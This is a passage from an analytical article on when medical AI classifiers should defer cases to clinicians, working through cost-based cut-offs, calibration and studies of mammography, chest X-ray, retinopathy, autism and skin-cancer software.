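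That is a good argument for using the software for triage. But matching radiologists does not make a positive result more likely to be right, and a clinic without a radiologist may still have a laboratory test. A clinic with neither should compare the 25% probability after a positive result with the action threshold. At that probability, treatment is worthwhile if the benefit to a person with tuberculosis is at least about three times the harm to a person without it. The radiologists' performance does not affect this calculation.

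Berz rejects the argument that a doctor is negligent for ignoring software that outperforms the average doctor, because negligence in English law depends on whether the doctor acted reasonably. She argues that a duty to follow the software would require regulatory approval, endorsement by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, and enough information for the doctor to understand a particular result. The last condition seems too strict, since doctors act on laboratory tests whose individual results come with no explanation. A predictive value measured in the clinic's own patients would arguably be more useful than a picture of which pixels influenced the score.

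The strongest argument for letting software confirm a diagnosis comes from Damar and Yaman's results for collapsed lungs, which doctors sometimes treat based on an X-ray alone. The software reported 61 collapsed lungs and was right about 59 of them (97%). The physician reported 56 and was right about 33 (59%). If the hospital lets the physician act on an X-ray alone, it would be hard to justify ignoring the software.

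However, acting on the software's result is justified by the 97%, not by the comparison with the physician. That figure comes from only 61 positive results, so the true value could plausibly be as low as 89%. It also depends on the 7% prevalence among patients who had a CT scan. At 1% prevalence, the same error rates would make a positive result right about 80% of the time. The doctor would still have to judge whether the lung needed draining, because some collapses seen on CT are too small to treat.

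## Rules that decide case by case whether to defer

The 97% predictive value for collapsed lungs is an average that probably covers both obvious collapses and cases that only just passed the cut-off. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, point out that converting a score into a yes or no loses information. One method they study keeps some of that information by using two cut-offs on the same score. The program returns a negative result below the lower cut-off and a positive result above the upper one. Everyone in between goes to another process, which may cost more but should make fewer mistakes.

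Risk can be spread unevenly across a classifier's scores. AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* describes a 2026 study in which Miglioretti and colleagues ran two algorithms on 3,468 screening mammograms. Radiologists had recalled 213 of the women and found cancer in 20 of them. The highest-scoring 2% of mammograms, about 69, included half of the 20 cancers. A woman in the top 2% therefore had about a 14% chance of a screen-detected cancer, compared with 0.3% for the rest.

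Even 14% is far too low to confirm cancer. Miglioretti and colleagues suggest using such a high cut-off only to choose which women get an immediate reading and perhaps further imaging the same day. With only 20 cancers, the true share of cancers that fall in the top 2% could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%.

### Setting the two cut-offs from costs

The engineer C. K. Chow derived the standard rule for when a machine should withhold its answer, in work on the automatic reading of printed characters. A medical version needs three costs in the same units: the cost of clearing someone who is ill (M, for a miss), the cost of confirming disease in someone who is healthy (F, for a false alarm) and the cost of deferring a case (D). For a patient with probability p of disease, the average costs are:

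- clear: pM
- confirm: (1 − p)F
- defer: D

Let p be the patient's probability of having the disease, and let M, F and D be the losses from a missed case, a false confirmation and a deferral. Clearing the patient has a lower expected loss than deferring when p < D/M, and confirming the diagnosis has a lower expected loss than deferring when p > 1 − D/F. The clinic should defer patients whose p falls between these two thresholds.

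Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 20, a false alarm as 4 and a deferral as 1. The clinic should then clear patients whose probability of disease is below 5%, confirm it in those above 75% and defer the rest. For the example classifier at 10% and 50% prevalence, the decisions match those in the earlier case with a further test, except that the clinic defers instead of testing. At 1% prevalence, even a positive result means only a 3% chance of disease, so the rule now clears everyone and there is no reason to run the classifier.

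These cut-offs are Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for an error-free further test. As before, they move closer together as the loss from deferring rises. Here they meet at 17%, the action threshold for these losses, when the loss from deferring is about 3.3.

### Adding the clinician's own mistakes

Chow's rule assumes that a deferred patient gets the right answer. If the clinician has sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the average cost of deferring is

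D + p(1 − Se)M + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)F.

For a clinician with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the lower cut-off rises from 5% to 6.6%, and the upper one falls from 75% to 48%. The upper cut-off moves so far because misses carry a heavy penalty. Deferring a patient with a 60% chance of disease gives an average penalty of about 2.3 (1 for the deferral, 1.2 for possible misses and 0.08 for possible false alarms), compared with 1.6 for confirming at once.

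With the average accuracy of the Zambian radiologists (76% sensitivity and 82% specificity), the clinic should defer only when the chance of disease is between 11% and 28%. At 10% prevalence, a positive result from the example classifier means a 26% chance of disease, which is still just inside that range.

This calculation assumes that the clinician ignores the score and is equally accurate on every kind of case. A clinician who knew that the classifier put the chance of disease at 60% would probably miss fewer ill patients, but an image that is hard for the classifier may well be hard for the clinician too. The clinic therefore needs to know how accurate its clinicians are on the cases it would send them, which may differ a lot from their overall accuracy.

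### Why the score has to be a true probability

Chow's cut-offs are probabilities of disease, so they work only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 4% of the people who get a score of 4% are ill. If 8% of them are ill, clearing each one carries an average loss of 1.6 instead of 0.8. Deferring each one would carry a loss of only 1, but the clinic can't tell from the score that deferring is better.

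A calibrated score can also stop being calibrated when the classifier moves to another clinic. Suppose the score is calibrated for a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, and a second clinic has a prevalence of 30% but otherwise similar patients. A patient at the second clinic who scores 4% has about a 14% chance of disease. If that clinic keeps the 5% cut-off without adjusting the scores, it will clear many people whom it should defer.

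In *ConfTriage*, Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026) tested how much calibration affects deferral. They gave large language models a one-sentence description of each of 955 lung nodules and asked how confident the models were that the nodule was malignant. They then adjusted the stated confidence with a two-parameter curve fitted on separate nodules, a method called Platt scaling. If the adjusted probability was between 22% and 78%, they sent the case to a neural network trained on CT images.

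The adjustment halved the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, from 8.5 to 4.2 percentage points. At the same cut-offs, the language model kept 76.5% of cases instead of 65.5%, and overall performance improved very slightly. The whole system classified 86.9% of nodules correctly, compared with 83.0% for the best language model alone and 85.1% for the image network alone.

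The 76.5% is a reduction in runs of the image network, not in radiologists' time. Radiologists had already examined every nodule, because the one-sentence descriptions came from their ratings of features such as margin and texture. Radiologists' opinions, not biopsies, also determined which nodules counted as malignant. Islam and colleagues left out nodules whose median rating was "ambiguous", which are the very cases for which a clinic would want a deferral rule.

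The cut-offs would also worry a lung specialist. They are equally far from 50%, which implies that a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad, and the language model can call a nodule benign when it has a 20% chance of being malignant. If a missed cancer is five times as bad as a false alarm, as in the example above, the lower cut-off should be much closer to zero.

Islam and colleagues also give an upper limit on the system's error rate. For a fixed pair of cut-offs and n independent test cases, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

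observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n).

The added margin is 8.9 points in each of the five test groups of 191 nodules. The average observed error rate was 13.1%, so the average limit is about 22%, and the limit in the worst group is 25.6%. One advantage of such a limit is that a hospital could calculate it from its own records. However, the researchers chose the cut-offs by comparing 51 candidates on predictions that included the test nodules, and the formula is valid only if the cut-offs are chosen without them. Correcting for this would raise the margin to about 13.5 points.

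### Learning when the clinician is more likely to be right

A rule based only on the classifier's uncertainty passes on the same cases whether a specialist or a trainee will decide them. Canetti and colleagues credit Madras, Pitassi and Zemel with the distinction between rejecting a case, which ignores who will decide it next, and deferring, which takes that person's strengths and weaknesses into account. Chow's rule in its basic form is a rejection rule. Learning to defer trains a model on past cases that include the clinician's answers, so it can learn where the clinician does better.

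Mozannar and Sontag proposed a method that adds "defer" to the list of answers a neural network can give. In its simplest form, training minimises this quantity, averaged over past patients:

−log q(true diagnosis) − e × log q(defer).

Here q is the share of confidence the network assigns to each answer, and e is 1 if the expert diagnosed that patient correctly and 0 if not. For a group of patients who look alike to the network, the loss is lowest when confidence in each diagnosis is proportional to how often it is true, and confidence in "defer" is proportional to how often the expert is right. The network therefore defers when the expert is more likely to be right than its own best guess.

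For example, suppose the network assigns a 70% probability to its diagnosis for one patient, and experts correctly diagnose 60% of similar patients. The network should keep that case. If it assigns a 90% probability to its diagnosis for another patient, but experts correctly diagnose 97% of similar patients, it should defer. A rule based on uncertainty alone, with a cut-off between 70% and 90%, would defer the first case and keep the second.

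This version treats misses and false alarms as equally harmful and ignores the clinician's time. Developers can adjust the training formula to account for the difference in harm and for the clinician's time, but the expert's past answers are harder to get. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) explains that when those answers are missing, developers can assume that deferring has the same value for every patient. In theory, the method then reduces to a cut-off on the network's own confidence, because the network has learned nothing about the expert.

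Liu and colleagues used this simplification when they compared three methods of choosing cases to defer. The first trained a network that could answer "defer". The second trained 50 networks and deferred patients on whom the networks disagreed. The third, their own proposal, gave a final network the 50 networks' answers and measures of their disagreement, and this final network could defer. They judged the results by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1.

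For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the proposed method deferred 36% of patients to reach an F1 score of 0.96 on the rest, while the plain "defer" network deferred 69% to reach the same score. For heart attacks, diagnosed from hospital discharge notes, the proposed method deferred 49% of patients to reach 0.90, little better than the 51% deferred by simply measuring disagreement between networks. In a third task, predicting from hospital records whether patients had other serious illnesses, the networks often gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, so disagreement was useless for deciding which patients to defer. The final network still improved the F1 score by 17% by deferring about half the patients.

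### CoDoC, a deferral rule for software that nobody can retrain

Hospitals usually aren't allowed to change the classifiers they buy. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns when to defer without retraining the classifier. CoDoC works without the images and needs three facts about each past case: the classifier's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, which came from biopsies for breast cancer and the Xpert test for tuberculosis.

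The researchers first fix a cut-off for the classifier. They then divide the past cases into four groups by whether the patient was ill and whether the clinician called them positive, and estimate how the scores are distributed in each group. For every possible score, CoDoC uses these distributions to compare the likely outcome of letting the classifier decide with that of letting the clinician decide.

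Above the classifier's cut-off, handing over a case changes the result only if the clinician calls it negative. That helps if the patient is healthy and hurts if the patient is ill. With a weight of λ on sensitivity and 1 − λ on specificity, CoDoC should defer at a given score when

(1 − λ) × (share of all healthy people who have that score and whom the clinician clears)

is greater than

λ × (share of all ill people who have that score and whom the clinician misses).

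Below the cut-off, the classifier should defer to the clinician when the weighted share of ill people the clinician would catch exceeds the weighted share of healthy people the clinician would flag as ill.

Suppose the scores just above the cut-off belong to 3% of healthy people and 2% of ill people, and clinicians clear 80% of those healthy people and miss 30% of those ill people. Deferring would then clear 2.4% of all healthy people and miss 0.6% of all ill people. If the two percentages are weighted equally, CoDoC should defer. The highest scores might belong to 0.2% of healthy people and 30% of ill people. Even if clinicians cleared half of those healthy people and missed only a tenth of those ill people, deferring would clear 0.1% of all healthy people and miss 3% of all ill people, so the classifier's positive result should stand.

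When the past cases include few cancers, many deferral ranges can look equally good, and some will do badly on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths the four distributions before comparing them, and the researchers use a separate set of cases to choose the amount of smoothing. Smoothing made almost no difference when data was plentiful, but it helped in a smaller American set of mammograms.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In the British programme, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this full process, it found about as many cancers as the radiologists had found alone. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives and 66% less reading work, because readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Their detailed results suggest that false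 positives fell by nearer to a fifth, with specificity rising from 96.1% to 96.9% and recalls falling from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women.

They also say that CoDoC beat double reading when it deferred to only one radiologist, using 0.15 readings per woman. This claim seems too generous. At that setting, specificity was slightly higher than with double reading (96.5% against 96.1%), but sensitivity was lower (64.4% against 67.6%), which means about one more missed cancer for every 2,000 women screened.

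The same mammography classifier was less accurate at an American screening centre. After the researchers retuned CoDoC on several thousand local cases, it sent more cases to radiologists. It then matched the sensitivity of the centre's radiologists with a specificity 3.2 points higher, while radiologists read fewer than half the mammograms. A deferral rule can partly compensate for a classifier that is less accurate at a new clinic, but only if the clinic has enough past cases with known outcomes to retune the rule.

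The researchers also tested how CoDoC chose between radiologists and five commercial products for reading chest X-rays in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Almost 24,000 people had both an X-ray and an Xpert test, and they used half of these cases for tuning and half for testing.

| | Software alone: sensitivity / specificity | With CoDoC: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 90.9% / 65.6% | 90.5% / 68.3% |
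| Product 2 | 89.5% / 62.5% | 89.3% / 64.2% |
| Product 3 | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Product 4 | 91.9% / 67.9% | 90.6% / 70.8% |
| Product 5 | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

The radiologists alone had 89.4% sensitivity and 62.4% specificity. For products 1 to 3, CoDoC cut false positives by 5 to 15% with almost no loss of sensitivity, but about every third or fourth person needed a radiologist's reading. For products 4 and 5, specificity rose but sensitivity fell, and the researchers did not count this as an improvement.

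They then checked whether any rule based on the score could have helped with those two products. They let CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral ranges and tuned it on the test cases themselves, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it still barely improved on the software alone. These two products were clearly better than the radiologists, and deferring to a radiologist didn't help much in any range of scores. A clinic can run the same check on its own records before it pays anyone to read deferred cases.

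CoDoC's results all come from old records. The researchers combined decisions that radiologists had made without the software, so they could not observe how radiologists behave when they know a computer has picked out the difficult cases for them.

### Two cut-offs in German breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues tested a simpler rule, called decision referral, in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). The rule applies two cut-offs to one score and uses no information about the radiologist's answers. Software labels mammograms below the lower cut-off as normal and counts those above the upper cut-off as suspicious. A radiologist decides the rest. The researchers worked for or with Vara, the German company that makes the software and paid for the study.

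They chose the two cut-offs on one set of mammograms, setting the lower one to reach a desired sensitivity and the upper one to reach a desired specificity. They then applied both to 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal mammograms from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

| Lower cut-off's target sensitivity / upper cut-off's target specificity | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share labelled normal by software |
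|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Software alone, one cut-off | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| 95% / 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| 97% / 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| 99% / 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software was less accurate than the average radiologist when it decided every case. When it decided only the cases with very high or very low scores and left the rest to the radiologist, the two together did better than the radiologist alone on both measures. The gains depended on the cut-offs. With the strictest upper cut-off and the loosest lower one, the programme could label almost three quarters of mammograms as normal and reduce false alarms, but it would find no more cancers. With the opposite choice, it would find 6 percentage points more of the cancers, but with more false alarms and less time saved.

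Sensitivity here is calculated only from cancers that screening found, so the figures look better than true sensitivity. If two radiologists and the panel that reviews their suspicious cases all missed a cancer, it does not appear in the data. Leibig and colleagues also compared their rule with one radiologist, although German screening uses two, and assumed that the radiologist would accept every decision the software made.

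Vara's software later went into everyday use with the same two cut-offs. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the software. It tagged 59% of that group's mammograms as normal, but radiologists could still read them, so the tag alone did not clear anyone.

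The upper cut-off worked as a safety net. If a radiologist called a high-scoring mammogram normal, the software displayed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 women turned out to have cancer. About 9% of the alerts led to a cancer that the radiologist had initially missed. With the error weights used earlier, a 9% chance of cancer justifies a second look but is far too low to confirm the diagnosis. The programme used the alerts only to prompt that second look.

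After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while recall rates were similar. But radiologists chose when to use the software, and only a randomised trial could rule out that this choice explains part of the difference.

### Whether the software or the doctor should go first

A clinic could let the doctor read every image and consult the software only when in doubt. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) compared this with letting the software go first. The task was to recognise acute respiratory distress syndrome in 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients with severe breathing failure. At least six physicians reviewed each X-ray, and the researchers judged each physician, and the software, against the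 majority opinion of the others.

| | Accuracy | Share of X-rays a physician must read |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 80.8% | 100% |
| Software alone | 84.7% | 0% |
| Physician first, software if the physician is unsure | 82.4% | 100% |
| Software first, physician if the software is unsure | 86.9% | 21% |
| Weighted average of both ratings | 87.1% | 100% |

Having the software read first worked better because it was better at identifying its own doubtful cases. On the 20.8% of X-rays it classed as uncertain, it was right 60% of the time and the physicians 70%. Passing those X-rays to the physicians should therefore raise overall accuracy by about 2 points, and it did. The physicians were unsure about only 5.6% of the X-rays. The software was much more accurate than they were on those, but there were too few to make much difference. Most of the physicians' mistakes were on X-rays they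 felt reasonably confident about, and a rule that uses the software only when the physician is unsure cannot correct those.

The physicians might have admitted to more doubt if they had known they could pass a case to the software. They had to look at most of these X-rays anyway, for example to check the position of a breathing tube, so the real saving would be smaller than 79%. The differences between the methods are uncertain because only 30 patients had the syndrome, all at one hospital.

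The software labelled a case uncertain when its estimated probability of the condition was between 36% and 64%. This range again treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but missing a case of this condition is probably worse than a false positive. A missed case may go without effective care, while a false positive can lead to gentler ventilator settings, which do comparatively little harm to a patient who doesn't need them. Chow's rule would therefore place both cut-offs lower.

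### When the classifier gives no result

Canvas Dx, a device for diagnosing autism in children aged 18 months to 6 years, gives no answer far more often than any of these systems. It combines a parent's questionnaire, a doctor's questionnaire and an analyst's ratings of home videos, and returns "positive", "negative" or "no result". The FDA authorized it in 2021 as an aid to diagnosis for children with suspected developmental delay, not as a stand-alone diagnostic test.

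In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder* (2022), Megerian and colleagues compared it with specialists' diagnoses in 425 children, about 29% of whom had autism. Among the children who got a result, sensitivity was 98.4% and specificity was 78.9%. But 68% of the children got no result. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

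| Device's answer | Children with autism | Children without autism | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 10.4 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 0.04 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 0.6 |

The device gave a positive result to 63 of about 122 children with autism, or roughly half, and a correct negative result to only 18% of the children without autism. Its 98.4% sensitivity is calculated only from children for whom it gave a result, though a parent might take it to mean that the device detects nearly every child with autism. Any classifier can improve its figures on decided cases by declining to decide more of the difficult ones.

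Figures for decided cases can also understate a device's positive predictive value. With 98.4% sensitivity, 78.9% specificity and 29% prevalence, the usual formula gives about 65%, but the actual value in the study was 81%. The two differ because the device gave no result for three quarters of the children without autism but only half of those with it, so autism was much more common among the children who got a result. To predict how the device would perform at another prevalence, a clinic needs the likelihood ratios in the table, which are calculated from every child tested. The ratio for a negative result is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed child.

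A child who gets no result can still see a specialist, as would have happened without the device, so counting every "no result" as an error would be too harsh. The average penalty over everyone tested is a fairer measure. With the earlier penalties of 20 for a miss, 4 for a false alarm and 1 for a deferral, the device's total is 20 + 60 + 290 = 370, compared with 425 for sending all 425 children to the specialist. On these assumptions the device is worth using, but it lowers the total by only 13%, much less than its accuracy on decided cases suggests. The specialist's own mistakes would add to both totals.

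Liu and colleagues report an overall score that includes deferred patients but assumes they are all diagnosed correctly, so a program that deferred everyone would get a perfect score. Researchers who know how often clinicians diagnose deferred cases correctly, as Farzaneh and colleagues did, should use that rate instead.

Deferral can also hide unequal treatment. Canetti and colleagues show that, among decided cases, a program can have the same sensitivity, specificity and predictive values in two groups even when the condition is more common in one of them. A rule that must decide every case normally can't do this unless it makes no mistakes. One way to do it is to defer cases from only one group. An autism device could therefore have the same accuracy for boys and girls among the cases it decides, while leaving many more girls to wait for a specialist.

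## Letting negative results stand without a clinician

CoDoC and decision referral let software make some positive decisions as well as negative ones. A more cautious policy treats only the classifier's negative results as final. People with a negative result go home or back to routine care, and a clinician assesses everyone the classifier flags. IDx-DR works this way, and so does the skin cancer software that discharged patients at two hospital sites.

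### The case for clearing only the negatives

When a classifier catches nearly every case, its negative results are rarely wrong, so clinicians who review them spend almost all of that time on patients without the disease. At 10% prevalence, clearing the example classifier's 635 negatives per 1,000 people without review avoids nearly two thirds of reviews but misses 5 people with the disease. If specialists are scarce, the time saved also shortens the wait for people who have the disease.

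The classifier may also miss fewer cases than the clinicians do. This is a weaker reason to let its negative results stand than it seems, because the clinicians will still miss some of the cases it flags, as in the earlier sequence of two tests. If the clinicians have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and their errors are independent of the classifier's, the clinic would miss 14 or 15 people, compared with 10 if clinicians reviewed everyone.

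Clearing people without review can still be the better policy. With the earlier weights of 20 for a miss, 4 for a false alarm and 1 for a clinician's review, clearing the 635 people results in 100 penalty points, all from the 5 misses. Reviewing them results in 771 points, of which 635 are for the clinicians' time. Clearing remains better unless a miss is weighted more than about 170 times as heavily as a review. At 50% prevalence, the classifier clears 375 people, 25 of whom are ill. Clearing then results in 500 points and reviewing in 495, so clearing no longer has an advantage.

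### What a negative predictive value leaves out

A high negative predictive value can largely reflect low prevalence. At 1% prevalence, a clinic that called everyone well without testing would be right 99% of the time but miss every case. This approach would have a negative likelihood ratio of 1, compared with 0.07 for the example classifier.

The likelihood ratio still does not reflect how serious each miss is. This matters in diabetic eye screening, for example, where misses range from early changes that need another photograph in a few months to disease that can soon cause blindness.

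The trial behind IDx-DR's 2018 authorization recruited 900 people with diabetes at 10 US sites. According to Healthcare IT News, 819 of them had both a result from the software and a grade from a specialist reading centre. The centre found more than mild retinopathy in 198 people. IDx-DR flagged 173 of them and gave a negative result to 556 of the other 621. The published sensitivity was 87.2% and the published specificity was 90.7%. The raw counts give a specificity of 89.5%, and the published figure is probably adjusted for the trial's preferential recruitment.

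These counts imply that a negative result multiplied the odds of retinopathy by 0.14. In the trial, 24% of people had the disease, as did 4% of those with a negative result. People with a negative IDx-DR result are due for a repeat test in 12 months, which matters because a 4% chance of disease would be too high to justify never examining them again. Newer software is more sensitive. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists three systems with FDA clearance, including EyeArt, which had 95.5% sensitivity when cleared in 2020.

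### Eight eye-screening systems on the same patients

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial systems on about 1.2 million photographs from 202,886 NHS screening visits in north-east London. Up to three human graders had already assessed each visit, and their final grade was the reference standard. About 12% of visits showed retinopathy serious enough to refer. The researchers had no commercial interest in the systems, and no company had used these photographs for training.

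The table gives the published sensitivities and predictive values. The other columns are calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows the number of misses among 1,978 visits with proliferative retinopathy, the most severe stage.

| System | Share of visits cleared | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value | Negative likelihood ratio | Proliferative cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
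| NEC | 26.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 0.04 | 10 |
| Eyecheckup | 35.1% | 95.8% | 98.5% | 0.11 | 49 |
| DRISTi | 50.2% | 87.2% | 96.8% | 0.23 | 26 |
| EyeArt | 51.5% | 98.2% | 99.6% | 0.03 | 12 |
| OphtAI | 65.9% | 89.8% | 98.1% | 0.14 | 83 |
| Retmarker | 67.3% | 83.7% | 97.0% | 0.22 | 45 |
| Remidio | 71.7% | 87.0% | 97.8% | 0.16 | 57 |
| MONA | 77.2% | 84.2% | 97.5% | 0.18 | 63 |

Every negative predictive value is above 96%, but calling everyone negative would have given a value of about 88%. DRISTi and EyeArt each clear about half of all visits, and their negative predictive values differ by less than 3 points. Yet DRISTi missed about 3,100 referable cases, while EyeArt missed about 440.

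A system with a better predictive value can also miss more of the most dangerous cases. OphtAI's predictive value is better than DRISTi's, but it missed about three times as many proliferative cases. MONA missed nearly 3,900 referable cases, about 97% of which were mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina. That damage can threaten sight, but the programme usually follows up such patients with more photographs after one, three or six months. Among the 18,887 referable cases with good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 that the programme had referred urgently to a hospital for retinopathy.

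AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025) quotes Rudnicka calling the systems "safe for use in the NHS". Her team mainly argues that all eight did at least as well as the programme's first-stage human graders on the two most severe grades. The graders marked 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable, and the systems flagged 95.8% to 99.5%.

That comparison favours the software. In the current programme, a first grader who sees any retinopathy passes the case on, whether or not it looks referable. Only a grade of "no retinopathy" normally ends the process, and the programme rechecks 10% of those cases. The fairer comparison for a policy of clearing negatives is therefore how often the first grader saw any retinopathy. First graders saw it in 98.4% of proliferative cases and missed about 32. DRISTi, EyeArt and NEC missed fewer, and the other five systems missed more. For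 the next most severe grade, first graders saw retinopathy in 99.4% of cases, which only EyeArt, Eyecheckup and NEC matched.

By this stricter test, only EyeArt and NEC did as well as the graders on both grades. They would clear about 52% and 27% of visits respectively, well below the 80% that Rudnicka and colleagues give as the possible reduction in human grading. Some of the differences between the systems and the graders are small enough to be due to chance. The comparison also favours the graders, because most of the cases they call clear are never reviewed again, so some of their misses do not appear in the data.

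Sensitivity for the two severe grades hardly varied by ethnicity, sex or deprivation. It varied more by age. For all referable disease, MONA's sensitivity fell from 90% in people under 30 to 76% in those aged 75 or over. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that cataracts and small pupils make older people's photographs harder to read. They also tested a rule that sends everyone with poor eyesight to a human grader whatever the software finds. The rule raised the lowest sensitivity among the eight systems from 84% to 87% and the smallest share of visits needing a grader from 23% to 35%.

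Eight of the 25 invited companies took part, so their results may be better than the whole market's. A miss may also do more harm now than when the researchers collected the photographs, in 2021 and 2022. In October 2023, the programme began to offer screening every two years instead of every year, so a missed patient on the longer interval waits twice as long for another chance of detection.

### How specificity limits the number cleared

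A classifier can clear many people only if it has reasonable specificity and most of the people it tests are healthy. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* reports that primary care doctors had a sensitivity of 83% in the study behind DermaSensor's authorization. DermaSensor's sensitivity was well above that, but clearing every lesion it classified as negative would have cleared fewer than one lesion in five.

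Plesner and colleagues measured the same limit for chest X-rays in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). They adapted a commercial program to give the probability that an X-ray showed anything abnormal and ran it on X-rays of 1,961 adults from four Danish hospitals. Gotkine (2024), in *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology in Chest Radiographs*, reports the specificity at three cut-offs. Because 62.8% of the X-rays were abnormal, even perfect software could have cleared only 37.2%. Per 1,000 X-rays, the results would be:

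| Sensitivity | Specificity | X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays among them | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 92 | 0.6 | 99.3% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 181 | 6 | 96.5% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 209 | 13 | 94.0% |

Lowering sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears about 90 more X-rays and misses between 5 and 6 more abnormal ones, or about 16 fewer readings for each additional miss. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only about 27 more and misses another 6, or about 4 fewer readings for each additional miss. A hospital could reasonably accept the first change but refuse the second.

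In a group with fewer abnormal X-rays, the same software would clear a larger share of X-rays, and its negative results would be more reliable. If only 10% were abnormal and the error rates stayed the same, the cut-off with 98.0% sensitivity would clear 48% of X-rays, with a negative predictive value of 99.6%.

The Danish data also show that equal sensitivity can hide a difference in safety. The radiologists' original reports had 87.2% sensitivity, and Plesner and colleagues set the software to match. Both then missed 12.8% of the abnormal X-rays, but the misses were different:

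| Type of miss, as a share of abnormal X-rays | Software | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Clinically significant | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Clinically insignificant | 6.5% | 8.1% |

The software made twice as many critical misses as the radiologists. If a critical miss counts as 20, a clinically significant one as 5 and an insignificant one as 1, the software's misses average about 5.5 and the radiologists' about 3.8. In HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*, Plesner attributes the difference to the clinical context that radiologists use and the software lacks. He concludes that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist before it can issue normal reports automatically.

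The software's critical misses fell to 1.1% or less at sensitivities of at least 95.4%. According to RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, Plesner estimated that the hospitals could have automated more than 20% of all their chest X-ray reports with fewer clinically relevant errors than in current practice. But the software needs to do better than the radiologists' 1.1%, because radiologists would still read the remaining X-rays and make critical misses of their own. If the software's critical misses were 1.1% of abnormal X-rays and the radiologists missed a different 1.1%, the hospital's total would be 2.2%. The stricter cut-offs in the table reduce the software's misses. At 99.0% sensitivity, it misses only 1% of all abnormal X-rays, critical or not.

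The study used old X-rays, and Plesner says that hospitals should test one of these cut-offs prospectively before wide use.

### DERM and urgent skin cancer referrals

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, already clears patients in the NHS. Staff photograph a suspicious spot with a smartphone and magnifying lens, and the software classifies it as one of several types of cancer, pre-cancer or benign lesion. Patients whose spot is labelled benign leave the urgent cancer pathway with advice on when to seek help again. An NHS dermatologist reviews the other cases remotely. Only about 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, so clearing the rest safely would free a lot of specialist time.

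The *Draft guidance* (2024) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on new treatments and devices, called for more research before the NHS used DERM. NICE's final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while services collect evidence. Services must monitor DERM's accuracy, and a health professional must review the results of people with black or brown skin. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

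DERM's supporters often cite its negative predictive value. Philpott (2024), in *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool*, gives it as 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who see patients in person. By those figures, cancer would be about five times as common among people cleared by dermatologists as among people cleared by DERM. The journal studies that NICE reviewed do not show a gap like this. The table applies the studies' error rates to 1,000 urgent referrals, 60 of which are cancer.

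| Study and reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cleared | Cancers missed | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study: DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% | 693 | 3.6 | 99.5% |
| 2024 study: remote dermatologists | 97.0% | 71.9% | 678 | 1.8 | 99.7% |
| 2023 study: DERM | 96.0% | 45.0% | 425 | 2.4 | 99.4% |
| 2023 study: dermatologists in person | 93.8% | 77.4% | 731 | 3.7 | 99.5% |

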